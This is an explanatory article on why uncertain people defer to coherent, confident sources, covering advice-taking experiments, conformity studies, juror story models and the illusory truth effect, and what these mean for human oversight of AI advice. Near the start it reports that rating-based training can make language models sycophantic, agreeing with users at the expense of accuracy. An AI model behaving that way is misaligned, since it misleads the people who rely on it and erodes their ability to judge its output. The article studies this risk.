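# Why people defer to coherent, reassuring and responsive sources when they are unsure, and what this means for human judgement as a safeguard against AI influence

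## Persuasion, trust and reliance, and how they are measured

People settle most questions with help from others, as when a patient takes a doctor's word about a rash or a driver follows a stranger's directions. Social psychologists have studied this influence since the middle of the twentieth century, partly as persuasion (when a message changes someone's mind) and partly as advice taking (how far people move towards another person's answer). People who are unsure often cannot check what a source tells them, so they judge it by features that are easy to notice, such as how well the account hangs together, how certain or comforting it sounds, and how directly it answers their question.

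Computer programs now give advice too, on a very large scale. Developers train a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, on a large amount of text until it can reply fluently to almost any message. They then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more likely to give answers that raters approve of. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, and that this training can strengthen sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

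Many plans for keeping AI systems in check rely on a person to read the output and decide whether to accept it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, argue that the harm an unreliable system can do depends on how far people come to believe its answers or follow its recommendations. This is true of systems that only give advice, though not of those that act by themselves, so the safety of advisory systems depends on how well people judge their output.

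### The terms, with one example

Suppose Mira estimates that two towns are 100 km apart by road. Her colleague Tom then tells her he thinks the distance is 140 km.

Persuasion is communication that changes what someone believes, wants or does. If Tom explains that the road loops round a lake, and Mira raises her estimate, he has persuaded her. Manipulation is influence that works by misleading people or bypassing their judgement. If Tom sells fuel and invents the lake so that Mira will order more of it, he has manipulated her. She may write down the same number in both cases, so nobody can tell persuasion from manipulation without knowing what Tom did.

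Trust is an attitude, in this case Mira's willingness to depend on Tom when she cannot fully check him. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what he says. Mira defers to Tom if she adopts his answer in place of her own judgement and writes 140. If she writes 110, she has relied on him a little without deferring. Calibration is how closely her reliance on Tom matches how often he is right, and measuring it takes many estimates. A well-calibrated Mira might rely on him heavily or hardly at all, depending on his record.

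Researchers have good reason to distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe how people first form an impression of how trustworthy a source is, then trust it to some degree, then perhaps act on that trust. Any of these steps may fail to lead to the next. They cite a cross-cultural study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which people said they trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones but revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants liked the AI's advice better, but the amounts they gave to charity did not differ after AI advice, human advice or no advice. A survey question about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do. Mira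 might also take Tom's figure without trusting him much, simply to save time.

Everett and colleagues argue that people treat AI systems as things they can trust, and form impressions of their honesty as well as their competence. Some philosophers object that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it in the proper sense, because it has no good will to count on. Everett and colleagues grant that this may be right about machines, but reply that people still respond to AI systems in this way.

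Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as accepting a wrong output or handing over a task that one should have kept, and underreliance as turning down help that would have been useful. In one of their examples of overreliance, lawyers filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had made up. Researchers need a standard for the right answer to apply either label, and that standard is easy to find for a court citation but much harder to find for advice about a marriage.

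### The judge-advisor procedure and the weight of advice

Psychologists turned the scene with Mira and Tom into a standard experiment. In the judge-advisor procedure a participant (the judge) makes a numerical estimate, sees an estimate from an advisor, and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the advice that the judge has travelled:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

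If Mira starts at 100 km, hears 140 from Tom and settles on 110, the weight is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored Tom, 0.5 means she split the difference, and 1 means she deferred to him completely.

Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, ran the procedure with photographs of a glass full of coins. Fifty participants estimated the number of coins in six pictures, then saw each picture again beside their own first estimate and a piece of advice, which the experimenters had set 20% above or below the true count. The average weight was 0.24. In another of their studies, participants who believed that the advice came from a trained expert gave it a weight of 0.51, against 0.20 for advice from a novice. Wang and Du also measured trust with a questionnaire, on a scale from 0 to 6, and it averaged 3.88 for the expert and 1.75 for the novice. Here attitude and behaviour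 did move together. (The expert's advice was in fact more accurate as well, so the experiment cannot fully separate the label from the quality.)

The best overall figure comes from *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 346 results from 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. With that weight, Mira's final estimate would be about 116 km.

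Psychologists say that people discount advice when they give it less weight than their own estimate, and they usually take 0.5 as the benchmark. The reason is statistical. Suppose that Mira and Tom are equally accurate and that their errors are independent and lean neither high nor low. If the variance of each one's error is σ², a final estimate that gives Tom's figure the weight *w* has an error variance of

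[(1 − *w*)² + *w*²] σ²

which is smallest at *w* = 0.5, where it is half of σ². At 0.39 it is 0.52 σ². Someone who always moved 39% of the way would thus collect nearly the whole benefit of averaging, and the discounting that the literature treats as a puzzle would cost almost nothing. The trouble is that few people behave like the average. Wang and Du point to earlier work in which people often did not adjust at all, and at other times averaged or adopted the advice entirely. A judge who ignores the advisor on six questions out of ten and copies him on the other four has an average weight of 0.4 and no gain in accuracy whatever, because every final answer is still just one person's estimate.

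The benchmark also depends on how accurate the advisor is compared with the judge. The best weight on the advice is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances, so if Tom's typical error is half of Mira's, she should move 80% of the way to his estimate. Bailey and colleagues found that people moved 32% of the way when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The pooled data can barely show whether people respond to real accuracy as well as perceived quality, because the researchers could code real accuracy for only 35% of the results.

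Weight of advice has weaknesses as a measure. Experimenters usually count a move away from the advice as zero, which pushes the average up. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, and if the two are very close, a tiny revision produces an enormous weight. Bailey and colleagues could not rule out publication bias, and their checks suggest that the true average may be somewhat lower than 0.39. Changing the statistic can also affect the result more than changing the advisor. In the forecasting experiment of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people gave a weight of 0.41 to a personal AI and 0.44 to a human expert, but when the researchers estimated a single pooled weight for the expert from the same kind of round, it was 0.55.

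On some questions, an answer can't move partway towards the advisor's, as when Mira must say which of two towns is nearer. Researchers can then count how often people switch from their first answer to the advisor's, a measure they call the switch fraction. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that counting agreement alone would make people who already held the advisor's view look as if they had relied on it.

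### Measuring persuasion in conversation

A conversation rarely contains a single piece of advice that someone accepts or rejects. A user may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, or adopt its framing of the problem without noticing. Most experiments on persuasion by chatbots therefore measure people's opinions before and after the conversation, rather than their responses during it.

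Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion as a change in opinion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. People may change a rating when they give it twice, or after any pleasant conversation, so the researchers counted as persuasion only the shift beyond the control group's, in percentage points. The AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points on average in the first two studies.

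An average shift of 14 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, and it doesn't measure how many people changed sides. A person can move from 10 to 40 and still be opposed, or change sides by moving only from 48 to 52. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also report switching. Of the people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. The size of the effect also depends on when it is measured. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, an immediate effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

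These designs measure persuasion but cannot measure calibration, because a policy proposal has no correct answer to score people's answers against. Jones and colleagues instead used two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with one correct answer. Participants chose an option, stated their confidence, discussed the question with an advisor assigned to argue for one side, and answered again. The researchers recorded the change in confidence and whether participants ended on the advisor's side, which let them test how people respond to an AI advisor that is always wrong.

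### Two routes to persuasion

None of these measures shows why someone's view changed. Around 1980, two groups of psychologists proposed very similar explanations. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo distinguished a central route, in which people think through the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they go by a cue such as the speaker's expertise or charm. Shelly Chaiken called the two modes systematic and heuristic processing. A cue is a feature of a source or message that people take as a sign that it is right. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2012) explains that careful thought needs both ability and motivation. People with little of either can still go by a speaker's credentials.

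*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) describes an experiment in which students read an interview where a likable or an unlikable university administrator gave two or six arguments for a proposal. Students who expected to discuss the same topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's likability made no difference. Those who expected to discuss a different topic were more persuaded when the administrator was likable, regardless of the number of arguments.

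Petty and his co-authors noticed a flaw in this test. A reader can see that six arguments are more than two without thinking about any of them, so the number of arguments may itself work as a cue. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman kept the number at eight and varied the quality. They played 145 students a recording that called for a compulsory final examination. Half believed it might be introduced the next year and half in ten years. The arguments were strong (statistics and data) or weak (opinions and anecdotes), and the students were told that the source was a high-school class or a national commission led by a Princeton professor. Students who thought the examination was ten years off agreed significantly more when the source was prestigious. For those who thought it was a year off, the source made no significant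 difference and the quality of the arguments mattered more.

The evidence is only suggestive, because each of the eight conditions had only about 18 students and the interaction between involvement and expertise was barely statistically significant. Students who heard strong arguments also rated the speaker as better qualified than those who heard weak ones did (7.6 against 4.9 on an 11-point scale), a bigger gap than the description of the source produced. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* reports an experiment that found influence in the other direction. When people cared about the task and read an ambiguous message, the source's credibility affected how they thought about its content. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, denied that there are two kinds of process. They argued that credentials and arguments are both evidence, and that people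 reason from them in the same way.

The dispute is still relevant to research on chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders who made more checkable claims in a conversation changed opinions more. They say they cannot tell from their data whether each claim was itself persuasive or whether people took the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

### Cue validity, and why deferring is usually sensible

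Whether it is wise to rely on a cue depends on its validity, meaning how closely it is associated with being right. If two people disagree about a distance on 100 occasions, and the one who sounds surer is closer to the truth on 70 of them, sounding sure has a validity of 0.7 in that setting. At 0.5 the cue is no better than chance, and below 0.5 the person who sounds less sure is more often right. Validity can change with the setting. A confident tone may be a good guide among people who have driven the road, but it does not help tell which salesman is right, because salesmen sound sure of everything.

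Chaiken suggested that people learn rules such as "statements by experts are usually true" from experience. Following such a rule saves effort, but it sometimes leads people to accept claims they would have rejected on closer scrutiny, or reject claims they would have accepted. She expected people to think harder when being right matters more to them than saving effort.

Deferring to others is often reasonable rather than lazy, because most of what anyone knows came from other people. People know their own date of birth only because someone told them, and very few have checked for themselves that the Earth goes round the Sun or that a medicine does what its label claims. Petty and colleagues quote an earlier paper's argument that, with limited time and attention, it may be irrational to scrutinise every contrary message that arrives in a day. The formula for the best weight also supports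 deference. As the judge's error grows relative to the advisor's, the best weight on the advice approaches 1, so someone who knows nothing about a question and has a competent source does best to defer completely. The difficulty is knowing whether the source is competent, which people usually have to judge from cues alone.

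## How uncertainty changes the weight people give to others

Someone can be unsure in several ways at once. Mira may not know how far apart the two towns are, which is uncertainty about an answer. She may doubt herself, wondering whether she is good at estimating distances or whether she belongs in her job. She may also have an unpleasant feeling of lacking control, perhaps because her firm has announced redundancies. These often occur together, but not always. Most people can be unsure of a distance without minding much, and someone who lies awake over redundancies may know the distance well.

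Mira's uncertainty about the answer is a direct reason for her to listen to Tom. Doubt about her own ability is a good reason only if the doubt is accurate, and worry about redundancies has no bearing on the length of a road. Psychologists have nevertheless claimed that all three make people rely on others, though the quality of the evidence varies widely.

People who take advice can also be unsure of the advisor. Mackinger, Jonas and Mühlberger (2017), in *When Advisors' True Intentions Are in Question*, surveyed 233 bank customers in November 2009, soon after the financial crisis began. They asked how confident the customers felt about their investments, whether the customers suspected the advisor of hiding information or pursuing his own interests, and whether they meant to keep using him. Doubt about the advisor predicted a lower intention to return much more strongly than doubt about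 the investment did (regression coefficients −0.58 and −0.17). A single survey cannot show causation, and the two kinds of doubt overlap because the investment questions also asked whether the customer had picked the right provider.

### Moving lights and straight lines

In a completely dark room, a small stationary light appears to drift, and there is nothing nearby to judge the movement by. Muzafer Sherif used this illusion in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935) to study people who had no way of knowing the right answer. He told 19 people that the light would move, and each estimated the distance 100 times while alone. Each person settled into their own range. One person's median estimate was 0.36 inches and another's was 9.62.

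Sherif then put people in groups of two or three, who called out their estimates in the same dark room. In four of the pairs, each person first did a session alone, and the two people's medians were on average 4.4 inches apart. By their third session together, the gap was about half an inch. Four other pairs did three sessions together first, and when Sherif later tested each person alone, they were still only 0.45 inches apart. They had probably come to believe the group's figure, since they kept to it when alone. Only about a quarter of the participants said the others had influenced them.

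People who had first formed a view alone converged less with the group. By the third session together, the estimates of pairs who had started alone were 0.54 inches apart, compared with 0.12 inches for pairs who had started together. The experimenter could also shift people's estimates by himself. In *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, Sherif reported that people who had been estimating about three inches tended to raise their estimates to five or six when told they were underestimating.

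The light never moved, so the correct answer was always zero. Sherif's groups agreed more and more closely on a figure that was wrong.

In the early 1950s, Solomon Asch tested how people respond to others when the right answer is clear. Participants said which of three lines matched another in length, a task that people tested alone get right close to 100% of the time (Jaeger, Lauris and colleagues, 2012). The other people in the room worked for Asch, and on 12 of the trials they all called out the same wrong line before the participant answered. About a third of participants' answers on those trials were wrong, and 74% of participants answered wrongly at least once.

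The result has held up. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland in 2023 with 210 participants. FORRT's *Conformity*, part of an online collection of replication studies, describes their design. Each participant sat with five confederates and judged ten sets of lines, and one group earned a Swiss franc for every correct answer. Franzen and Mader reported errors on 33% of the critical trials without the payment and 25% with it.

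In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard introduced two terms for why people conform. Informational influence is copying others because one thinks they are probably right. Normative influence is going along with others to avoid disagreement or disapproval, even if one thinks they are wrong. Sherif's light experiment is the standard example of informational influence and Asch's line experiment of normative influence, though some of Asch's participants told him afterwards that they had begun to doubt their own judgement.

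Researchers can test whether people have been persuaded or are only going along with others by letting them answer in private, where disagreeing has no social consequences. In *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, Wright, Memon and colleagues review experiments in which witnesses to the same event discuss it. Many witnesses still repeat the other person's mistakes when questioned alone. They also describe the investigation into the murder of Jill Dando, a British television presenter. Only one of the 16 witnesses at the first line-up identified the suspect, Barry George. She then shared a taxi with other witnesses, and one who had not felt confident enough to pick anyone was "95% sure" after the ride. A court convicted George, and another later overturned the conviction.

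Informational influence depends on how good people think the other person's information is. In another experiment that Wright and colleagues describe, pairs of people looked at the same pictures. The researchers told some people they had looked for half as long as their partner, and others twice as long. Those who thought they had looked for less time were more likely to accept their partner's version.

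### What happens when people care more about being right

If people copy others only to avoid an awkward disagreement, they should copy less when a mistake is costly. If they copy because they think the others know better, they might copy more. In *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996) tested both possibilities by varying the task's difficulty and apparent importance.

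Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The Importance of the Task* (2016) describes an experiment in which participants saw a photograph of a person, then tried to pick that person out of a line-up of four. On the critical trials, two confederates answered first and gave the same wrong answer. In the easy version, the photograph stayed on the screen for 5 seconds and the line-up for 10. In the difficult version, they stayed for half a second and one second. The researchers told some participants that this was only a pilot study, and others that it was an important measure of eyewitness ability and that the most accurate would receive $20.

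In the easy version, participants gave the confederates' wrong answer on about 33% of critical trials when the task seemed unimportant and 16% when it seemed important. In the difficult version, the rate rose from 35% when the task seemed unimportant to 51% when it seemed important.

The participants in the difficult version behaved sensibly. They had barely seen the faces, and two people's agreement is usually better evidence than one glimpse. Deferring failed because the confederates were always wrong on those trials, which the participants had no way to know.

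### The rule for combining two estimates

When the errors of judge and advisor are independent and lean neither high nor low, the rule for the best weight is

weight on advice = own variance / (own variance + advisor's variance)

where the variance is the square of a person's typical error. If Mira is typically wrong by 40 km and Tom by 20, the variances are 1,600 and 400, and the best weight is 1,600/2,000 = 0.8. Her final estimate will then typically be about 18 km out, which is better than either of them would do alone.

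Suppose, however, that Tom's typical error is really 60 km, and Mira still gives him a weight of 0.8. The variance of her final estimate is

0.2² × 1,600 + 0.8² × 3,600 = 2,368

which makes her typical error about 49 km. She would have done better to ignore him and stay at 40. The table shows what happens for other values of Tom's error, with Mira's own error fixed at 40 km.

| Tom's real typical error | Best weight on his advice | Mira's error at the best weight | Mira's error at a weight of 0.8 |
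|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 0.80 | 18 km | 18 km |
| 40 km | 0.50 | 28 km | 33 km |
| 60 km | 0.31 | 33 km | 49 km |
| 80 km | 0.20 | 36 km | 64 km |

Even the worst Tom in the table is worth listening to a little. In general, taking advice beats ignoring it as long as the weight given to it is less than twice the best weight, so someone who knows little has a lot of room for error. If Mira's own typical error were 80 km, the best weight on a Tom whose typical error is 60 km would be 0.64. Giving him 0.8 would leave her about 51 km out, compared with 80 km on her own.

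Mira's uncertainty therefore justifies deferring to Tom only if she is also roughly right about how reliable he is, and being unsure about the distance doesn't help her judge that. The rule also assumes independent errors. In Sherif's experiment everyone saw the same illusion, so combining their estimates could never bring them nearer to the true answer, zero. The rule works even less well if Tom sells fuel and always adds 30 km, because his exaggerations would not cancel out over many journeys, as honest mistakes tend to.

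### Where people depart from the rule

People discount advice even when they know how good it is. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Participants stated their confidence, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and then answered again. Each participant met seven advisers, which differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched it.

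For every trial, the researchers calculated the best final answer possible with the information available. Participants relied more on better advisers, but they gave too much weight to their own judgement and confidence. Their answers fell furthest short of the best possible answer when the adviser was good. The same errors persisted in the second experiment, where the researchers told participants their own accuracy and each adviser's. These advisers had no intentions or interests of their own, so suspicion can't easily explain the result.

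People do shift in the direction the rule requires when they are less sure. In another of their coin-counting studies, Wang and Du blurred the photographs for about half of the 94 participants. Those with blurred pictures gave the advice a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.36 for those with clear pictures, a difference that was only just statistically significant. They were less confident in their own estimates but trusted the advice no more, so the extra weight seems to have come from doubt about themselves.

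Anxiety appears to have a similar effect. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reported eight experiments comparing anxious participants with participants in a neutral mood. The anxious participants sought more advice and relied on it more, and the researchers traced this to the participants' lower confidence in their own judgement. The anxious participants also failed to distinguish good advice from bad, or advisors with a conflict of interest from those without one. In terms of the rule, they adjusted for their own variance but not for the advisor's.

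That result would be important to anyone who studies frightened or distressed advice-seekers, but it needs independent replication. Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four papers, not including the anxiety paper. She denies the misconduct.

Some people are also more eager than others to settle on any answer rather than stay unsure. Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues call this the need for closure, and they argue that it makes people seize on early information and hold on to it. In a 1993 experiment, Kruglanski, Donna Webster and Laura Klem had pairs of people discuss a legal case, sometimes beside a noisy printer, because they expected noise to make thinking tiring and a quick answer attractive. With the noise, people who had no firm opinion became easier to persuade, and people who already had one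 became harder to persuade. So the wish to end uncertainty can increase deference or reduce it, depending on whether the advice comes before or after a person has made up their mind. Similarly, Sherif's pairs converged less when they had first judged alone.

Compensatory control theory holds that people who feel they lack control make up for it by finding order elsewhere, for example in a powerful God or government. In 2008, Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky reported that people who had been made to feel they lacked control saw more images in meaningless visual noise and more conspiracies behind ordinary events. If that is right, distress could draw people towards tidy explanations whether or not they are true.

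Later attempts to repeat these effects have mostly failed. Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder published their result in 2018 as *Experimental Manipulations of Personal Control do Not Increase Illusory Pattern Perception*. Another replication that year, in the Netherlands and the United States, tested whether reminding people that they lack control strengthens belief in a controlling God, and found no good evidence that it does. Aaron Kay, who had led the original work on that question, co-wrote the replication. People who feel powerless may still turn to others for help, but the experiments give little reason to think that briefly feeling powerless changes what they believe.

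### Fewer people say "I don't know" when an AI answer is available

In the experiments described so far, participants had to give an answer. Outside a laboratory, people who are unsure can also admit that they don't know. In a July 2026 preprint, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested whether people still do so when an AI system offers an answer.

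Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. Some participants could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong. In Study 1a, the first experiment, the model replied live. In the others, participants saw one of three answers it had given earlier. Study 4 displayed the answer automatically, as search engines now often do, while in the other studies participants had to ask for it.

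In half of the conditions in Studies 2 to 4, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer.

| Study | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
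| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853) | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With an AI answer available, almost nobody declined. Participants with the AI also gave fewer correct answers, so some must have abandoned a correct answer they would otherwise have given. Yet they felt much more confident. In Study 2, average confidence on a 0–100 scale was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it when no money was at stake.

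Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often, and that the AI's presence would weaken this effect. The results did not support the second prediction. Money raised refusals by a few points at most when the AI was available, and this increase was not reliably smaller than the increase without the AI. Money did reduce reliance on the AI. In Study 2, participants asked it about 4.9 of the six questions when paid for accuracy and 5.4 when not. Their accuracy with the AI rose in all three studies that offered payment.

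Baron and colleagues found the opposite with difficult photographs, where people copied more when accuracy mattered. The two experiments differ in many ways. Baron's participants had to choose someone from the line-up, faced two people who agreed with each other, and did not lose money for a wrong answer. Nobody has tested which of these differences explains the opposite results.

The payment scheme shows where participants went wrong. With equal rewards and penalties, answering pays only for someone who is more than 50% likely to be right. The participants with AI in Study 2 reported an average confidence of 73.5 when money was at stake, so answering made sense given their confidence. On the study's averages, someone with the AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions and someone without it about 7 cents. Those without the AI also answered too often, since declining every question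 would have cost nothing. The error that lost the AI users money was in judging the source's reliability, the half of the calculation that Mira's uncertainty does not help her with.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the result can't be explained as sensible delegation because the advice was wrong, but the participants did not know that. The researchers also put their questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These stronger models were often right, although all three failed on the hardest question, so someone used to assistants of that quality would have had good reason to expect a correct answer. The experiments show that people did not notice when the advice was bad, but not whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually good. In that case, saying it less often might be an improvement.

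There are other reasons for caution. Every question was about a film, the sums of money were small, and the researchers did not record whether participants looked anything up. At least one of the 18 stored answers, that the turtle is green, was acceptable under the researchers' marking scheme, and another, about a white football kit with blue trim, was arguably half right. Someone who copied the AI every time would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%, close to the 7% to 11% scored by participants who had AI and no money at stake.

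Near-total copying is very different from the usual discounting of advice. One likely reason is that judges in advice-taking experiments write down their own estimate before they see the advice, and they tend to defend it. Here participants could look at the AI's answer before committing to one, and most of them probably had no answer of their own about an obscure detail of a film.

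## Coherence: why an account that hangs together seems true

People who cannot check an account against the facts can still check whether its parts agree. Coherence is how well those parts fit and support one another. It can mean logical consistency, where all the statements could be true at once, or explanatory coherence, where some statements explain others. People easily confuse both with fluency, which is how little effort a message takes them to read or understand.

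Suppose Mira asks Tom why the drive is 140 km when she had guessed 100, and he gives one of these replies.

| Tom's reply | Free of contradiction | Parts explain one another | Easy to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inter-urban separation: 140 km. Lacustrine ichthyofauna: chiefly pike." | yes | no | no |
| "Cessation of transit over the bridge necessitates circumnavigation of the lake, whence an increment of 40 km." | yes | yes | no |
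| "It's motorway the whole way, so you'll fly along. Those narrow lanes take hours." | no | no | yes |

None of the columns records whether the reply is true. The second reply is the best explanation of the three, but the bridge may be open.

The philosopher Paul Thagard published the best-known theory of explanatory coherence in 1989. In his theory, two statements cohere if one helps to explain the other, or if together they help to explain a third. Statements that contradict each other incohere, and an explanation coheres better when it needs fewer assumptions. Thagard applied these principles in a computer program called ECHO, which links statements that explain one another, makes rival statements weaken each other, and adjusts the strength of every statement until the strengths stop changing. He ran it on Lavoisier's case against the phlogiston theory of burning and on two murder trials.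 He also gave reports of observations some credibility even when nothing explained them. Without that rule, a coherent fairy tale could score as highly as a good scientific theory.

### Why jurors believe the better story

Jurors cannot investigate for themselves, and they hear from witnesses who each saw only part of what happened. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, proposed that jurors turn the testimony into a story and then pick the verdict that matches it best. Jurors prefer the most coherent story, which in this theory means one that is complete, consistent and plausible. A complete story has all the parts people expect, such as an event that starts things off, a goal, an action and its consequences.

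Pennington and Hastie had already interviewed mock jurors and found that those who reached different verdicts told different stories. But the jurors might have chosen a verdict first and then built a story to justify it. To test whether the story causes the verdict, the researchers kept the evidence the same and changed only how easy it was to turn into a story.

They recorded a summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defence, and played it to 130 students. Each side's statements came either in the order the events happened (story order) or in the order witnesses gave them at the trial (witness order). The students then chose between murder and not guilty. The table shows how many chose murder.

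| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Given the same 100 statements, 78% of people convicted when the prosecution's case was easier to follow, and 31% when the defence's was. When both sides used the same order, about 60% convicted, whichever order it was. In a later experiment, the same two researchers found that people remembered the evidence equally well in every condition, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference.

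Each group had only about 32 people, so any one of these percentages could be off by 15 points or so, but the gap between the highest and lowest is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. There seems to have been no large preregistered replication (one with a plan published before data collection). The students also decided alone after hearing a recording, whereas real jurors deliberate. Even so, the Open University's *Jury decision making* describes the story model as the most popular psychological theory of how juries decide.

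Story order is a poor cue to the truth because it depends on how a lawyer arranges the evidence, not on what the defendant did. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, concluded that jurors give too much weight to consistency and plausibility, and too little to witnesses' credibility and the strength of each inference. They also found that jurors judge plausibility by comparing a story with ones they already know. Many people think of kidnapping as a stranger taking a child for ransom, and crimes that are legally kidnapping but don't fit that picture lead to fewer convictions. Hastie and Pennington warned that they had studied typical criminal cases, not extremely violent or politically charged ones.

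### When tidy evidence makes people too confident

In 1973 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the "illusion of validity", the confidence people feel when evidence fits their conclusion neatly, even if the evidence is weak. In one experiment, people predicted students' college grades from pairs of aptitude tests. The researchers told them that every test predicted grades equally well, but that scores were highly correlated in one pair and not in the other. Most people felt more confident when they used the correlated pair.

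They had it the wrong way round. If two tests each have a correlation of *r* with grades and a correlation of ρ with each other, the best prediction from both has a correlation with grades of

√(2*r*² / (1 + ρ))

If two tests each correlate at 0.5 with the outcome they predict, their combined correlation with it is 0.71 when the tests are uncorrelated with each other. When the tests correlate at 0.8 with each other, the combined figure is only 0.53, hardly better than a single test. The correlated scores look more convincing because they tend to agree, but they agree because they measure much the same thing.

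Leaving evidence out can have the same effect. In 1996 Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Tversky gave people either one side or both sides of a legal dispute and asked them to predict how a jury would vote. Those who read only one side were less accurate and more confident, although they knew another side existed.

Adding details can also make an account more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example, from 1983, concerns Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

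Experts also sometimes judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. At a forecasting conference in 1982, one group of professionals estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The first group's average was 0.14%, and the second's was 0.47%. The invasion gave the break a cause, so the two events together made a better story, even though they were less likely than the break alone.

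The conjunction fallacy appears reliably when researchers repeat the original problems, but wording strongly affects how often. Tversky and Kahneman asked people about heart attacks among men in a health survey. When they asked for percentages, 65% of people committed the fallacy, but when they asked how many men out of 100, only 25% did. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig argued that many people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", which would make their answers less foolish. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias, when it occurs*, a 2021 replication, found that wording does not explain all of the fallacy.

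The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann offered a more charitable explanation in 2003. If people hear the statements about Linda as reports from someone who may or may not know her, a detailed report that fits what they already know suggests that the speaker does know her, so they could reasonably trust the longer report more. This is a sensible theory of testimony, but it explains the experiments poorly. It predicts that statements from reliable sources should produce more conjunction errors than statements from unreliable ones. Andreas Jarvstad and Ulrike Hahn tested this in 2011 and found no increase.

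### Repetition, ease of reading and prior knowledge

A message that is easy to read can seem truer for that reason alone. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often.

Repetition also makes a statement easier to process. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements, some true and some false, on each of three occasions two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared every time. Their average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while the ratings of new statements barely changed. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

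The finding that repeated statements seem truer than new ones has held up well. A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues found a small to medium effect across 51 studies. In a preregistered 2021 study by Emma Henderson, Daniel Simons and Dale Barr, 567 people gave repeated statements an average truth rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The effect was largest immediately after people first saw the statements, and much smaller but still present a month later.

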